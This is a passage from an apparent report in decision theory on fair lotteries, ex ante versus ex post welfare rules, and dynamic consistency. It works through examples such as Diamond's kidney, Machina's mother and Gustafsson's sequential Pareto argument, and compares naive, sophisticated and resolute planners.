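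Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, summarise the results so far. Some lotteries are exactly envy-free ex ante and envy-free up to one item ex post. Others guarantee everyone a proportional share in expectation and approximate versions of a fair share in every result. Stronger combinations are known for small groups, and there is similar work on electing committees. So when there are several goods to divide, a lottery can give people fair chances without giving everything to one person. Envy-freeness up to one item doesn't help with a single kidney, because removing the kidney from the recipient's share leaves nothing to envy, and so every allocation passes.

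Igarashi and Oh ask when a division of goods of uncertain value that is envy-free ex ante also has the best chance of being envy-free ex post. In the fishers' example, it may have almost no chance, because the distribution of fish in the unexplored ground is extreme. Suppose instead that each good's value is a sum of independent draws from one common distribution, with more draws for better goods. Daily catches that follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counting events, fit this description. If there are two people and their values for each good follow the same distribution, a division that is envy-free ex ante then maximises the probability of being envy-free ex post.

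Their proof also gives the size of that probability. Under such a division, both shares contain the same number of draws, so Tina is as likely to prefer Sam's share as her own, and the same goes for Sam. If p is the chance that a person finds the two shares exactly equal, the chance that neither envies the other is ((1 + p)/2)². When exact ties are practically impossible, this is a quarter, so even the best available division leaves somebody envious three times out of four. With three or more people, the result can fail for some distributions, although it still holds for the Poisson.

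Barak and Talgam-Cohen examine maximin in a setting where people may lie. A group has to choose where to build a facility, such as a library, and everyone wants it close to them. The ex ante objective is to minimise the highest expected distance for any person, and the ex post objective is to minimise the expected distance of whoever ends up farthest away. If two people live 2 miles apart, building halfway puts each of them 1 mile away. Tossing a coin to choose between their homes also gives each an expected distance of 1 mile, but one of them always ends up 2 miles away.

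Building the library halfway lets someone at one end of the street pull it closer by claiming to live farther out. Barak and Talgam-Cohen therefore require that nobody can reduce their own expected distance from the library by misreporting where they live. On a line, tossing a coin between the two most distant reported homes meets this requirement and minimizes the highest expected distance. For the ex post objective, the best rule that meets the requirement can give a distance 1.5 times the optimum.

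The toss is optimal on the ex ante objective only because that objective depends only on the worst off, which makes the result less attractive than it sounds. Under the toss, everyone's expected travel distance is half the length of the street. Building halfway would leave the people at the ends with the same distance, but anyone near the middle would have hardly any distance to travel.

For locations in a plane, Barak and Talgam-Cohen construct a rule that keeps the highest expected cost within 1.598 times the optimum. They also prove that no rule that meets the requirement can do better than 1.605 times the optimum on the ex post objective. The ex ante objective is therefore strictly easier to satisfy in both settings. This advantage disappears when locations have many dimensions, such as positions on many separate political issues, because both ratios then approach 2. A group can achieve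 a ratio of 2 without randomness by always building at the same person's reported location.

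## Dynamic consistency: why a fair plan gets reversed

Harsanyi remarked that a hospital need not follow the coin it tosses. This raises a problem that is hard to see when looking at a single choice. A welfare rule that favoured tossing the coin may favour something else once the coin has landed. Whether it does depends on how the rule treats chances that people had but no longer have.

### Decision trees and three requirements

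Economists and philosophers represent a series of choices as a decision tree. The tree branches at choice nodes (drawn as squares), where the planner picks an option, and at chance nodes (drawn as circles), where something like a coin toss settles what comes next. Each path ends in an outcome. A plan specifies what to choose at every choice node that the planner could reach by following the plan.

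Take the earlier choice between a safe option, worth 1 each to Ann and Bob, and a toss for a prize worth 3. Suppose the planner sees how the coin lands and can then either award the prize to the winner or fall back on the safe option. The tree has one choice node after heads and another after tails, so there are four plans:

| Plan | Expected utilities | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always award the prize | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.25 | 1.5 |
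| Award it only on heads | (2, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Award it only on tails | (0.5, 2) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Never award it | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Before the toss, the ex ante Nash and maximin rules both rank always awarding the prize first.

Three requirements on choices in decision trees look reasonable. Separability requires the same choice at any two nodes with the same possible futures, whatever came before them. Reduction requires a plan to be valued the same as a one-off lottery that leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Dynamic consistency requires the planner to carry out the plan that was best at the start, unless something unforeseen happens.

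A rule cannot satisfy reduction, separability and dynamic consistency in every decision tree if it reverses a ranking when the same third prospect is mixed into both options. Suppose a rule ranks p above q, but ranks a lottery between q and r above the same lottery with p in place of q. Let a chance event determine whether the planner gets to choose between p and q or everyone simply gets r. By reduction, the best plan is to choose q, because that plan is equivalent to the higher-ranked lottery. But once the planner reaches the choice, r is no longer possible, and separability requires choosing p. The planner therefore abandons the plan, violating dynamic consistency, even though the plan already allowed for this outcome of the chance event.

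For the Nash rule, p can be (1, 1), q can be (3, 0) and r can be (0, 3). The rule ranks p above q because their products are 1 and 0. But it ranks a fair coin between q and r above a fair coin between p and r, because the products of expected utilities are 2.25 and 1.

### After the coin lands

Suppose the coin lands heads. The planner now compares (3, 0) with (1, 1). Nothing is uncertain any more, so each person's expected utility is the utility they will get.

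| Rule | Award the prize, judged before the toss | Award the prize, judged after it | Safe option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Product, ex ante | 2.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimum, ex ante | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Product, ex post | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimum, ex post | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A planner who applies either ex ante rule again after the toss takes the safe option, whether the coin lands heads or tails. The best plan before the toss was to award the prize in both cases, but the planner never awards it, and Ann and Bob each get 1 instead of an expected 1.5. Under the plain sum and the two ex post rules, the toss doesn't change the planner's choice.

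The reversal can also leave both people worse off for certain. Suppose the toss causes a delay that reduces every utility by a tenth. The plan to toss and award the prize still gives each person an expected 1.35, which is better than an immediate 1 each under both ex ante rules. After the toss, however, the planner compares (2.7, 0) with (0.9, 0.9) and chooses the equal outcome. Both people end up with 0.9 when they could have had 1 at the outset.

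This planner acts on the best available plan without considering whether they will later depart from it. Gustafsson (2022) calls this naive choice in *Money-Pump Arguments*. A planner with foresight would take the safe option at once, avoiding the loss but giving up the fair plan.

Diamond's original kidney example contains no such reversal, because after the toss the hospital is indifferent between the patients and can follow the coin. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, add a third patient to create one. The hospital can give the kidney to Ann, or it can toss a coin between Bob and Cara, which slightly reduces the kidney's value to whoever receives it. Suppose the kidney is worth 1 to Ann and, after that reduction, 0.95 to Bob or Cara. If the hospital adds up the square roots of the patients' expected utilities, giving the kidney to Ann scores 1. The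 toss gives Bob and Cara an expected utility of 0.475 each and scores 1.38, so the hospital plans to toss. But once the coin has picked Bob, giving him the kidney scores only 0.97, so the hospital gives it to Ann instead. Two patients get nothing either way, so the hospital changes course to avoid waste, whereas the planner in the safe-or-toss case did so to avoid inequality.

Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the hospital has a reason for changing its mind. Before the toss, it could give two people a chance, but when it looks at the choice afresh afterwards, no option does so. This may not show that dynamic consistency is a mistaken requirement, because the hospital could foresee the change, and if it always reconsiders in this way, Bob and Cara never had a chance.

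### Machina's mother

The best-known version of the problem comes from Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). A mother has one indivisible treat and two children. She does not mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either. She tosses the coin and one child wins. The other can then argue that she should toss again, because she preferred a toss to handing over the treat before and should still prefer it now.

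Suppose the mother evaluates her options afresh after each toss. Let the treat be worth 1, and call the children Ann and Bob. Under the ex ante Nash rule, giving the treat to Ann scores 0 and tossing for it scores 0.25. These scores are the same after Ann wins, so the mother tosses again, and the same happens after every later toss. Even if each round reduces the treat's value by 1%, the rule still favours another toss over giving the treat to the winner, which scores 0. After 69 rounds, half the value is gone and neither child has had any of it.

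Bradley and Stefánsson answer that a second toss would make the chances unequal. If the mother tosses again when Ann wins but not when Bob does, Ann's overall chance of the treat is a quarter and Bob's is three-quarters. So a mother who cares about equal chances has a reason to refuse a child who asks for another toss only after losing. This argument does not rule out tossing again whoever wins, because one extra toss in every case leaves both chances at a half. But that policy gains nothing, and if the mother keeps repeating it, she never hands over the treat.

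Both replies take into account how the mother reached her present choice. *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency* (Trautmann and Wakker, 2010) makes the same point with a game in which the person who lost the draw decides what happens next. A random device proposes giving a whole pie to either a responder or a passive player, with equal probability. If the responder accepts, the division stands. Otherwise, neither player gets anything.

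Before the draw, a plan to accept either division gives both players an expected half of the pie. A plan to reject the unfavourable division gives the responder the same expected half but leaves the other player with nothing. A responder who wants equal chances therefore plans to accept. If the unfavourable division is drawn, accepting it gives (0, 1), while rejecting it wastes the pie and gives (0, 0). A responder who now considers only the result will reject the division to keep the shares equal.

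Trautmann and Wakker think the responder should accept, because the earlier chance of getting the whole pie is still relevant even though the responder didn't get it. But they expect many people to reject, because people see the whole decision tree before the draw and only the actual division afterwards. They say any parent of two or more children will have seen a child accept a fair procedure and then reject its result. Laboratory experiments, covered in a later section, have since looked for such reversals.

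### A series of choices that is worse for everyone

Ex ante rules have one clear advantage over ex post rules that favour equality, which is that they satisfy ex ante Pareto. Gustafsson shows that this advantage does not survive when the planner makes more than one choice. A fair coin determines which of two choices the planner faces:

| | Equal option | Unequal option |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | (1, 1) | (1.6, 0.5) |
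| Tails | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1.6) |

Ex ante prioritarianism applies a concave function f to each person's expected utility and adds up the results. By the time the planner chooses, the coin has landed and both options are certain. With the square root, the equal option scores 2 and the unequal one scores 1.26 + 0.71 = 1.97, so the planner chooses the equal option on heads and again on tails. Seen from before the toss, however, the plans compare as follows:

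| Plan | Ann's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal option either way | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unequal option only on heads | 1.3 | 0.75 | 2.006 |
| Unequal option only on tails | 0.75 | 1.3 | 2.006 |
| Unequal option either way | 1.05 | 1.05 | 2.049 |

The planner ends up following the plan with the lowest score, even though the opposite plan gives both people a higher expected utility. This violates a sequential form of ex ante Pareto, which rules out a plan if another feasible plan gives everyone a higher expected utility.

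The result holds for any strictly concave f, not just the square root. If the bonus ε is small enough, a fall of δ below 1 lowers f by more than a rise of δ + ε above 1 raises it. Gustafsson's argument against ex post prioritarianism relied on the same fact.

The unequal option gives one person 1 + δ + ε and the other 1 − δ, so it scores less than the equal one at each node. But choosing it at both nodes gives each person an expected utility of 1 + ε/2, which is more than 1. The choices themselves involve no risk, so the argument covers every separable prioritarian rule, however it handles risk. With the figures above (δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1), the Nash and maximin rules fail in the same way, since the unequal option has a product of 0.8 and a minimum of 0.5.

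One might object that the better plan isn't feasible, because the planner cannot make a later self carry it out. Gustafsson answers that the only obstacle is how the planner would choose later, and that choice is what we are trying to evaluate. Someone who could keep a promise but won't cannot use their unwillingness as an excuse. Another objection is that nobody can intend to follow a plan they know they will abandon. Gustafsson replies that such an intention may be irrational, but that does not make it impossible.

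He concludes that there is no good reason to accept the Pareto principle for single choices but reject it for sequences, so the standard argument for preferring ex ante to ex post prioritarianism fails. This seems right for a planner who reconsiders at every node, but the two views still differ before the toss. The ex ante planner agrees with Ann and Bob that the unequal plan is best, and would let each of them give up almost 0.05 to guarantee that someone carries it out. An ex post prioritarian would refuse the guarantee even if they had to give up nothing for it.

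### Avoiding free information

A planner who expects to reverse a good plan has a reason to avoid learning whatever would trigger the reversal. Suppose the coin for the prize of 3 has already landed but is covered by a cloth. If the planner now irrevocably decides to award the prize to the winner, Ann and Bob each expect 1.5. If the planner looks first, each will get 1. Looking first therefore lowers each person's expected utility by 0.5, even though looking itself takes nothing from them. Under the ex ante Nash rule, the planner should let each of them give up any amount of utility less than 0.5 to keep the coin covered.

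This cannot happen if the planner maximises the expected value of a fixed social utility W. Such a planner can look under the cloth and still do what they would have done without looking. They will do something else only if it has a higher value of W, so on average the information helps or makes no difference. A planner who follows an ex ante rule cannot count on ignoring what they see, because seeing the coin changes the expected utilities to which they apply the rule.

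Bradley and Stefánsson argue that avoiding information in this way can be reasonable. If a doctor has already seen that the coin landed heads, assigning heads to Ann amounts to giving her the kidney. To give both patients a chance, the doctor has to assign the sides before looking. They cite the economist Marciano Siniscalchi, who finds the usual term "information aversion" misleading because the doctor avoids the information only to equalise chances and doesn't dislike information as such.

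For the same reason, the doctor cares about when uncertainty resolves, and values assigning the kidney by coin more before the coin lands than after. Myerson's linearity condition rules out this dependence on timing.

The kidney case is a good defence of covered coins, because a toss whose result the doctor already knows gives Bob no real chance. The defence is weaker when one option is safe and equal. Teresa must choose between a medicine that gives both children 0.8 and one that gives one child 1 and the other 0.65. If she applies maximin to expected utilities, she chooses the unequal medicine while she doesn't know which child it favours, and the equal one if she finds out. She therefore has a reason to refuse even a free test that would tell her. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's view that she ought to find out seems more plausible here, because her ignorance doesn't help the child who will get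 0.65.

### Why ex post rules do not reverse

An ex post rule that maximises the expected value of W avoids reversals for a simple arithmetical reason. For a fair coin,

E[W] = ½E[W | heads] + ½E[W | tails],

where E[W | heads] is the expected value of W once the coin has landed heads. What the planner does after heads affects only the heads term, and what the planner does after tails affects only the tails term. The best plan therefore consists of the best choice after heads and the best choice after tails, and those are the choices the planner will want to make on arrival. The same reasoning covers longer trees if we start from the last choices and work backwards.

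The product of expected utilities does not split up in this way. Ann's expected utility combines what she gets on heads with what she gets on tails, and the rule then multiplies the result by Bob's. So how much it matters to give Bob something on tails depends on what he would have had on heads. Rules that take the product or the minimum of utilities within each state, and then average over states, do split up.

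Ex post prioritarians are dynamically consistent, but they violate ex ante Pareto, as described earlier. In Gustafsson's example, an ex post prioritarian using the square root chooses the equal option after either result, as the ex ante prioritarian does, but also prefers that plan beforehand. The equal plan scores 2 and the unequal one 1.97, even though both people have better prospects under the unequal plan. The ex post rule also assigns no extra value to tossing a coin for a single kidney. Only weighted sums of utilities avoid both the reversal and the Pareto violation.

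Dynamic consistency also requires W to stay the same throughout, which for some rules means continuing to count people after they die. Under Fleurbaey's rule, as described earlier, Ann should keep a certain 2 rather than gamble on 5 or 0 if Bob has 2. Suppose Bob will have died by the time Ann chooses, with his lifetime utility settled at 2. If the planner then drops him from the calculation, Ann's gamble scores 2.5, more than the certain 2, and the planner reverses the earlier decision.

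The economist Peter Hammond makes the same complaint in Mongin's *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* (2019). He says that maximising average utility leads to inconsistent choices unless one keeps track of everyone back to the origin of our species, and perhaps further, since our ancestors interbred with Neanderthals. Additive rules such as ex post prioritarianism avoid this problem because past people contribute the same amount to every option.

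### From consistent choice to independence

Critics ask why society's ranking should obey the expected-utility axioms, and Hammond offers a reason that does not refer to individuals. He had been uneasy that an allocation that was equal and efficient before the risk was resolved would seldom be equal afterwards. He tells Mongin that in 1980 he realised his earlier argument about choices without risk would yield the independence axiom if he added chance nodes to the decision tree. He took this to show that dynamic consistency requires an ex post approach.

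Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, developed the argument in full. In the summary he gives Mongin, it has three axioms:

- The theory must apply to every finite decision tree, or at least to enough of them for the proof.
- What is acceptable at a node must be what would be acceptable if the part of the tree that starts there were the whole tree.
- The acceptable consequences must depend only on which consequences are possible, so that two trees offering the same set lead to the same results.

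Hammond calls the second axiom dynamic consistency and the third consequentialism. In this report's terms, the second combines separability with carrying out the plan, and the third plays the same role as reduction.

The axioms rule out circular preferences even without chance nodes. Suppose a planner would choose an apple over a banana, a banana over a coconut, and a coconut over an apple. At least one fruit must be acceptable when all three are on offer; say it is the apple. Now suppose the planner can either take the banana or go on to choose between the apple and the coconut. A planner who goes on will take the coconut, so the apple is never the result, although the same three fruits are available. The same argument excludes the banana and the coconut.

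To derive independence, let a chance event with probability α lead to a choice between p and q, and let everyone get r otherwise. If p is better than q, a planner who reaches the choice must take p, by the second axiom. The tree therefore leads to p with probability α and r otherwise. By the third axiom, a planner who chooses directly between the two mixtures must choose the one that contains p. So mixing r into both options doesn't change which is better. α has to be positive, because if it were zero, both plans would lead to r and be equally acceptable, and the axioms would imply indifference between any p and q.

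If the planner's preferences are also continuous, the planner must maximise expected utility. By Harsanyi's theorem, a planner who also satisfies ex ante Pareto must add up people's utilities.

*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) starts the argument from predictable regret instead. It borrows an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85 because the difference seems trifling. If he already had the car, he would never pay that much for a radio, so he can see before buying that he is making a mistake. This regret differs from disappointment at bad luck, which even a sensible gambler may feel. Hammond proves that preferences can guide a person through every finite decision tree without predictable regret only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy independence,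 along with a similar condition for events without given probabilities. The planner who pays for a toss and then falls back on the safe option resembles the man buying the radio.

### Does separability beg the question?

Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen reject the second axiom, which requires a choice in the middle of a tree to be the same as it would be if the tree began there. Hammond replies that if the past can matter after a chance event, it could also matter when there is no risk, and the argument against circular preferences would then fail. Yet both Machina and McClennen readily assume that preferences are transitive. Hammond also worries that we could never evaluate a decision without investigating everything that came before it, including any resolutions people had made.

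The first reply shows that his critics need another argument for transitivity, which they may have. The second describes an inconvenience that is already part of ordinary fairness. A hospital that has promised a kidney to the winner of a coin toss must know who won, just as a court must know who paid for the car.

A more basic objection is that requiring people to ignore the past presupposes that someone like Diamond is wrong, because if it matters that Bob had a chance, then the past matters. Bradley and Stefánsson raise the same objection to using information avoidance and sensitivity to timing as evidence against fairness. Both follow from caring about how chances are distributed, so they are objectionable only if caring about that is objectionable. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues more generally that if people value prospects in their own right, and not just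 for their possible outcomes, how they behave in a series of choices cannot show them to be irrational.

The objection defends some violations of independence better than others. Bradley and Stefánsson compare fairness with a pattern in individual choice that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In a draw from 100 tickets, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble in which ten tickets pay $5 million, 89 pay $1 million and one pays nothing. But if those 89 tickets pay nothing under either option, many people prefer the resulting 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Only the payout on the 89 tickets has changed, and it is the same under both options, so the pattern violates independence.

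Now suppose people learn before choosing that none of the 89 tickets has come up. In both cases they then choose between a certain $1 million and a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. They can avoid risk or regret equally well in either case, and what the other tickets would have paid gives them no reason to choose differently. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore keep separability here and reject reduction, because the choice made after the news differs from the one-off choice made before it. They think fairness is different because Bob's chance was part of how the hospital treated him, and that remains true after the coin has landed.

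That distinction also separates the fair rules from one another. The case for Diamond's coin concerns how a planner responds to people's claims, which gives the planner a reason to look back at the toss, while the case for prioritarianism concerns how badly off people are. In Gustafsson's example, the coin determines which options are available but does not settle anyone's claim. Once it lands heads, a planner who chooses (1.6, 0.5) over (1, 1) knowingly gives Ann the larger share at Bob's expense. Gustafsson argues that priority for the worse off then favours the equal option, and that it would be strange to give weight to expectations from before the toss once everyone knows the result. For a prioritarian, then, separability does not seem to beg the question, and the conflict with sequential ex ante Pareto remains.

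## Ways of keeping to a fair plan

A planner who follows an ex ante rule may toss a coin to be fair and then want to ignore the result. Decision theorists distinguish three ways of dealing with this, which they call naive, sophisticated and resolute choice. Planners with the same welfare rule and decision tree can reach different outcomes depending on which of these they use.

### Three planners and one tree

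Suppose three planners all use the ex ante Nash rule. Each can give Ann and Bob 1 each immediately, or toss a coin for the prize of 3, with the delay that reduces every utility by a tenth. After the toss, each planner can still award the prize or divide equally.

The naive planner from the previous section adopts whichever plan looks best at each choice, and so tosses the coin and then divides equally.

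A sophisticated planner works backwards from the last choices in the tree, which economists call backward induction. This planner predicts that they would divide equally after a toss, so they treat the toss as an offer of 0.9 each and take 1 each instead. A resolute planner finds the plan that is best at the start and carries it out, even where they would choose differently if they reconsidered.

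| Planner | First choice | After the toss | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Toss | Divide equally | (0.9, 0.9) |
| Sophisticated | 1 each at once | (no toss) | (1, 1) |
| Resolute | Toss | Award the prize | (1.35, 1.35) |

The sophisticated planner never breaks a plan, but only because they never adopt the fair one. Bradley and Stefánsson report that most decision theorists nevertheless think rationality requires sophisticated choice.

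The online essay *On The Independence Axiom* defends resolute choice by pointing out that Hammond's theorem derives independence from dynamic consistency and separability together. Dynamic consistency alone is enough to prevent exploitation, so a planner who keeps it but gives up separability can violate independence without being exploited. The essay at first made the same claim about sophisticated choice, but added a correction after the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that sophisticated choosers can end up paying for something they could have had for free.

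In the prize example, suppose there is no delay, but an outsider offers to guarantee that the winner gets the prize, in return for a tenth of everyone's utility. Without the guarantee, the sophisticated planner expects to divide equally, which gives Ann and Bob 1 each. The guarantee raises their expected utility to 1.35 each, so the planner accepts. A resolute planner would have given them an expected 1.5 each without giving up any utility to an outsider.

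Such guarantees are common in practice. Trautmann and Wakker suggest that firms provide them when a team has attractive tasks that it cannot divide. Someone who dislikes unequal results might walk out after an unlucky draw, but a contract can keep them in the team as long as the job is worth having over the long run. A hospital could publish its allocation rule and let somebody else apply it. A guarantee helps only if the decision tree includes the option of making one. Gustafsson points out that his own example does not include it, and that adding it would be cheating.

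### Which moment counts?

Resolute planners can keep to a plan without outside help, but they need a moment from which to evaluate it. Gustafsson examines a resolute version of ex ante prioritarianism that privileges one moment. The planner calculates everyone's expected utilities from that moment and, at every later choice, follows the plan that scores best on those figures. In his example with a coin toss and two possible choices, a planner who calculates from before the toss picks the unequal option however the coin lands. Ann and Bob then each have an expected utility of 1.05 rather than 1, so the violation of sequential ex ante Pareto disappears.

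Gustafsson's first objection is that the privileged moment is arbitrary. Whoever draws a decision tree chooses where it begins, and could always have added earlier events. The choice matters in the earlier example of a prize worth 4 to Ann and 1 to Bob, where the Nash rule gives Ann an 87.5% chance if the planner counts from before the toss, but only 50% if they count from after it.

Gustafsson objects to the proposal that each agent should count from the first choice they ever faced. Suppose Ann chooses if a coin lands heads and Bob chooses if it lands tails, so that each faces their first choice after the coin has landed. Both count from that point and pick the equal option, and together they carry out the plan that is worse for both.

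To avoid this, everyone could count from the same moment, such as the beginning of time. But a person has an expected utility at a given moment only if they have a level of well-being in every outcome still possible then. At the beginning of time, it was possible that any of us would never be born, and Gustafsson doubts that someone who never lives has any level of well-being. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey have suggested either counting non-existence as zero or using each person's expectation on the assumption that they exist.

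Both remedies have problems. Each of us had only a minute chance of being born, so if non-existence counts as zero, everyone's expected utility at the beginning of time was close to zero. A rule that gives priority to people with low expectations would then favor people mainly for having been unlikely to be born. If we instead calculate each person's expectation on the assumption that they exist, an option can make someone less likely to be born without changing their expectation.

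Counting from the distant past also weakens the concern for equality. Suppose that, at the privileged moment, there is one chance in 1,000 that the planner will ever have to choose between (1, 1) and (1.6, 0.5), and that otherwise Ann and Bob get 20 each. The choice can change their expected utilities by only a few ten-thousandths, and the square-root curve is practically straight over that range. The planner therefore picks the unequal option because its total is higher, as someone who just adds up utilities would. The further back resolute planners look, the closer their individual choices come to following Harsanyi's sum, with weights that depend on what each person could expect at the privileged moment.

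Diamond's hospital can answer the charge of arbitrariness better than a prioritarian can. If the coin matters because two patients have equal claims on a kidney, the natural moment to count from is when the hospital has a kidney and both patients have a claim on it. The exact moment may be unclear, but it doesn't depend only on how someone drew the decision tree. A prioritarian has no corresponding moment, because prioritarians are concerned with how badly off people are.

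A defence of resoluteness must also explain why the planner should follow the plan when the time comes. Thornley summarises another of Gustafsson's arguments, that resolute choosers either act against their preferences at the moment of choice, which seems irrational, or change their preferences to fit the plan, which does not defend their original preferences. Gustafsson adds that even if adopting a plan could change what a planner prefers, it could hardly change how good the outcomes are.

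*On The Independence Axiom* replies that a planner can have preferences about the whole course of events rather than about each step. Such a planner neither overrides nor changes any preference. This is coherent, but it doesn't explain why Bob should get 0.5 when he could have had 1. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser but denies that rationality requires anyone to be one. It suggests that rationality applies to individual actions, not to sequences of them. If so, a planner who keeps to a fair plan needs a reason that still holds at the later choice.

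### A chance as a benefit

Bradley and Stefánsson find such a reason in their case with three patients. The hospital can give Ann a kidney worth 1, or toss a coin between Bob and Cara, which reduces the kidney's value to 0.95. A sophisticated hospital foresees that it would give the kidney to Ann even after a toss, so it gives it to her at once. Bradley and Stefánsson think this is too pessimistic about people's ability to use coins fairly, since people do so all the time even though they could reconsider once the coin has landed.

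Their explanation is that the plan to toss benefits both Bob and Cara by giving each a chance. If chances are valuable in themselves, and not just as a means to a kidney, part of this benefit remains however the coin lands. A hospital that then gave the kidney to Ann would destroy the benefit. So a hospital that cares about fair chances still has a reason to follow the result after the toss.

Suppose the hospital adds up utilities, and a genuine 50% chance of winning adds 0.1 to Bob's utility and 0.1 to Cara's, whoever wins.

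| Plan | Value of the kidney | Value of the chances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann at once | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Toss, then give it to Ann anyway | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Toss and obey | 0.95 | 0.2 | 1.15 |

Obeying the coin has the highest total both before and after the toss, so the hospital can predict that it will obey, and it tosses the coin. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz calls this kind of reasoning "wise choice". It is sophisticated because the planner takes their own later choices into account, and resolute because they keep to the plan. They can do so without acting against their preferences, which avoids Thornley's dilemma.

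It is unclear how a later decision could destroy a chance that somebody has already had. If the hospital is disposed to ignore the coin, Bob and Cara never had a chance, and the table is right to give the second plan no credit for one. But if the hospital would have obeyed the coin had it landed tails, and breaks its plan only because it landed heads, then Cara did have a half chance and keeps whatever that was worth. Only Bob's benefit disappears. With these numbers, breaking the plan would then be worth 1.1, which is still less than 1.15, but the margin is smaller than it first appears.

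The same reasoning rules out another toss if Cara asks for one after losing, because a second toss would make the chances unequal, as in the case of the mother and the treat. Another explanation is that the kidney belongs to Bob once he has won it and Cara no longer has a claim to it. Bradley and Stefánsson mention this explanation and consider it compatible with theirs.

In the kidney case, a chance needs to be worth only a little for the argument to work. If breaking the plan destroys the benefit to both patients, anything above 0.025 each is enough to make up for the 0.05 that the toss costs. It takes much more when the alternative to obeying is an equal division. Suppose Ann has won the toss for the prize of 3, without any delay, and the planner can award it to her or give both people 1. Let v be the value to each of having had a chance, which they keep only if the planner awards the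 prize. Under the Nash rule, the planner should award it if

(3 + v) × v > 1,

which requires v to be more than about 0.3, or a tenth of the prize. Under the maximin rule, v has to be more than 1. The mere fact of having had a chance would then have to be worth more to Bob than his share of the equal division. Bradley and Stefánsson's argument is convincing where breaking the plan would only avoid a little waste, but it gives much less support to planners who toss for large inequalities.

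Bradley and Stefánsson also do not defend resoluteness in general. They consider an example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or green in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or green" than on "red or green". Each time they prefer the bet with a known chance of winning. Suppose they learn, before betting, that the ball is not green. Both choices are now between red and black, and a resolute person would bet on red in the first and black in the second, because of plans made when green was possible. Bradley and Stefánsson think this amounts to ignoring what the person has learned. Unlike in the case of Bob and Cara, the original plan has not given anyone anything that it would be a loss to take away.

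### Counting unfairness as part of the outcome

Whether the hospital violates separability depends on how we describe the outcomes. If "Bob gets the kidney" is a complete description, the hospital's choice depends on a toss that is over, and separability fails. If the description includes the chances that people had, the hospital is choosing the better of the outcomes it can still bring about, and separability holds. In either case, the hospital has to remember the toss. We return to this requirement when discussing artificial agents.

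Broome prefers to put fairness into the outcomes. As *Treating Broome Fairly* explains, he holds that fairness requires us to treat equal claims equally and that it depends on how people fare relative to one another, so we can't tell whether Bob has been treated fairly without comparing his treatment with Ann's. If the hospital gives Ann the kidney outright, Bob's claim has counted for nothing. If he loses a fair toss, he still goes without the kidney but has had the same consideration as Ann.

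In the original case with two patients, suppose the unfairness of giving Ann the kidney outright reduces Bob's utility by 0.2. Giving it to her outright is then worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and tossing a coin for it is worth 1, so tossing is better by Harsanyi's sum. Independence and statewise dominance still hold. The argument for indifference fails because it assumed that (1, 0) was the same outcome with or without a toss. The temptation to ignore the result of the toss also disappears, because giving the kidney to the loser of a fair toss would be unfair to the winner.

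This solution is neat, but it may be too easy. *On The Independence Axiom* argues that if outcomes can include anything about their context, no behaviour could ever violate independence, so the axiom would have no force as a standard of rationality. If Machina's mother kept tossing a coin for the treat, she could say that each further toss made getting the treat a different outcome. Her choices would be consistent by this standard even though no child would ever get the treat.

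Broome accepts that the requirements of rationality would have no force without some limit on what people can reasonably care about. Gustafsson proposes that we treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires us to be indifferent between them. Ann's winning a kidney fairly and her getting it through favouritism count as different outcomes, because it is reasonable to care about fairness. Gustafsson does not think it is reasonable to care, for its own sake, about having kept to a plan. The reasons for making the plan may have lapsed, and having made it is not a further reason to follow it. He also rules out an intrinsic dislike of having been exploited, since by then the loss is a sunk cost. His limit therefore allows Broome's description of the kidney case but not a general defence of resolute choice.

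Such a limit gives independence some content again, but that content comes from a view about what is reasonable, not from the axiom. Harsanyi and Diamond disagree about whether it is reasonable to care how a lottery distributes chances. If it is, Diamond's preference for the coin satisfies independence once we describe the outcomes properly. If it isn't, the preference is a mistake whatever axioms we accept. We can't use independence to settle this dispute, because we have to settle it before we can tell which preferences satisfy independence.

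We can at least test whether a particular redescription gives the real reason for a preference. In the Allais case, Thornley suggests that people avoid a small risk of nothing because they would be especially disappointed to miss an almost certain prize, which makes that "nothing" a different outcome. A participant in the discussion of the essay proposes a variant in which the money goes to a cause and the person choosing never learns how much it received. If people still choose the same way, disappointment cannot be the explanation. Thornley knew of no experiment like this. In the kidney case, one could ask whether the hospital should toss a coin even if the patients would never know. Anyone who says yes must think the unfairness lies in how the hospital treats Bob, since his feelings would be the same either way.

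Redescription also creates a technical problem. To place outcomes on a utility scale, we have to compare having each one for certain with lotteries over others. But nobody can have "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" for certain, because if she is certain to get it, the toss isn't fair. Hammond's argument has a similar problem, since an outcome that includes its own history fits only into decision trees with that history. Once outcomes include this much information, the theorems apply only if people have preferences about prospects that could never occur.

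*Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism* (Stefánsson 2015) extends Richard Jeffrey's decision theory to cover things that might have happened but didn't. The value of an actual outcome can then depend on what could have been, so Ann's getting the kidney may be better if Bob would have got it had the coin landed the other way. The theory models this dependence explicitly, whereas adding "fairly" to the description of the outcome leaves it implicit.

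### Garrabrant's couple

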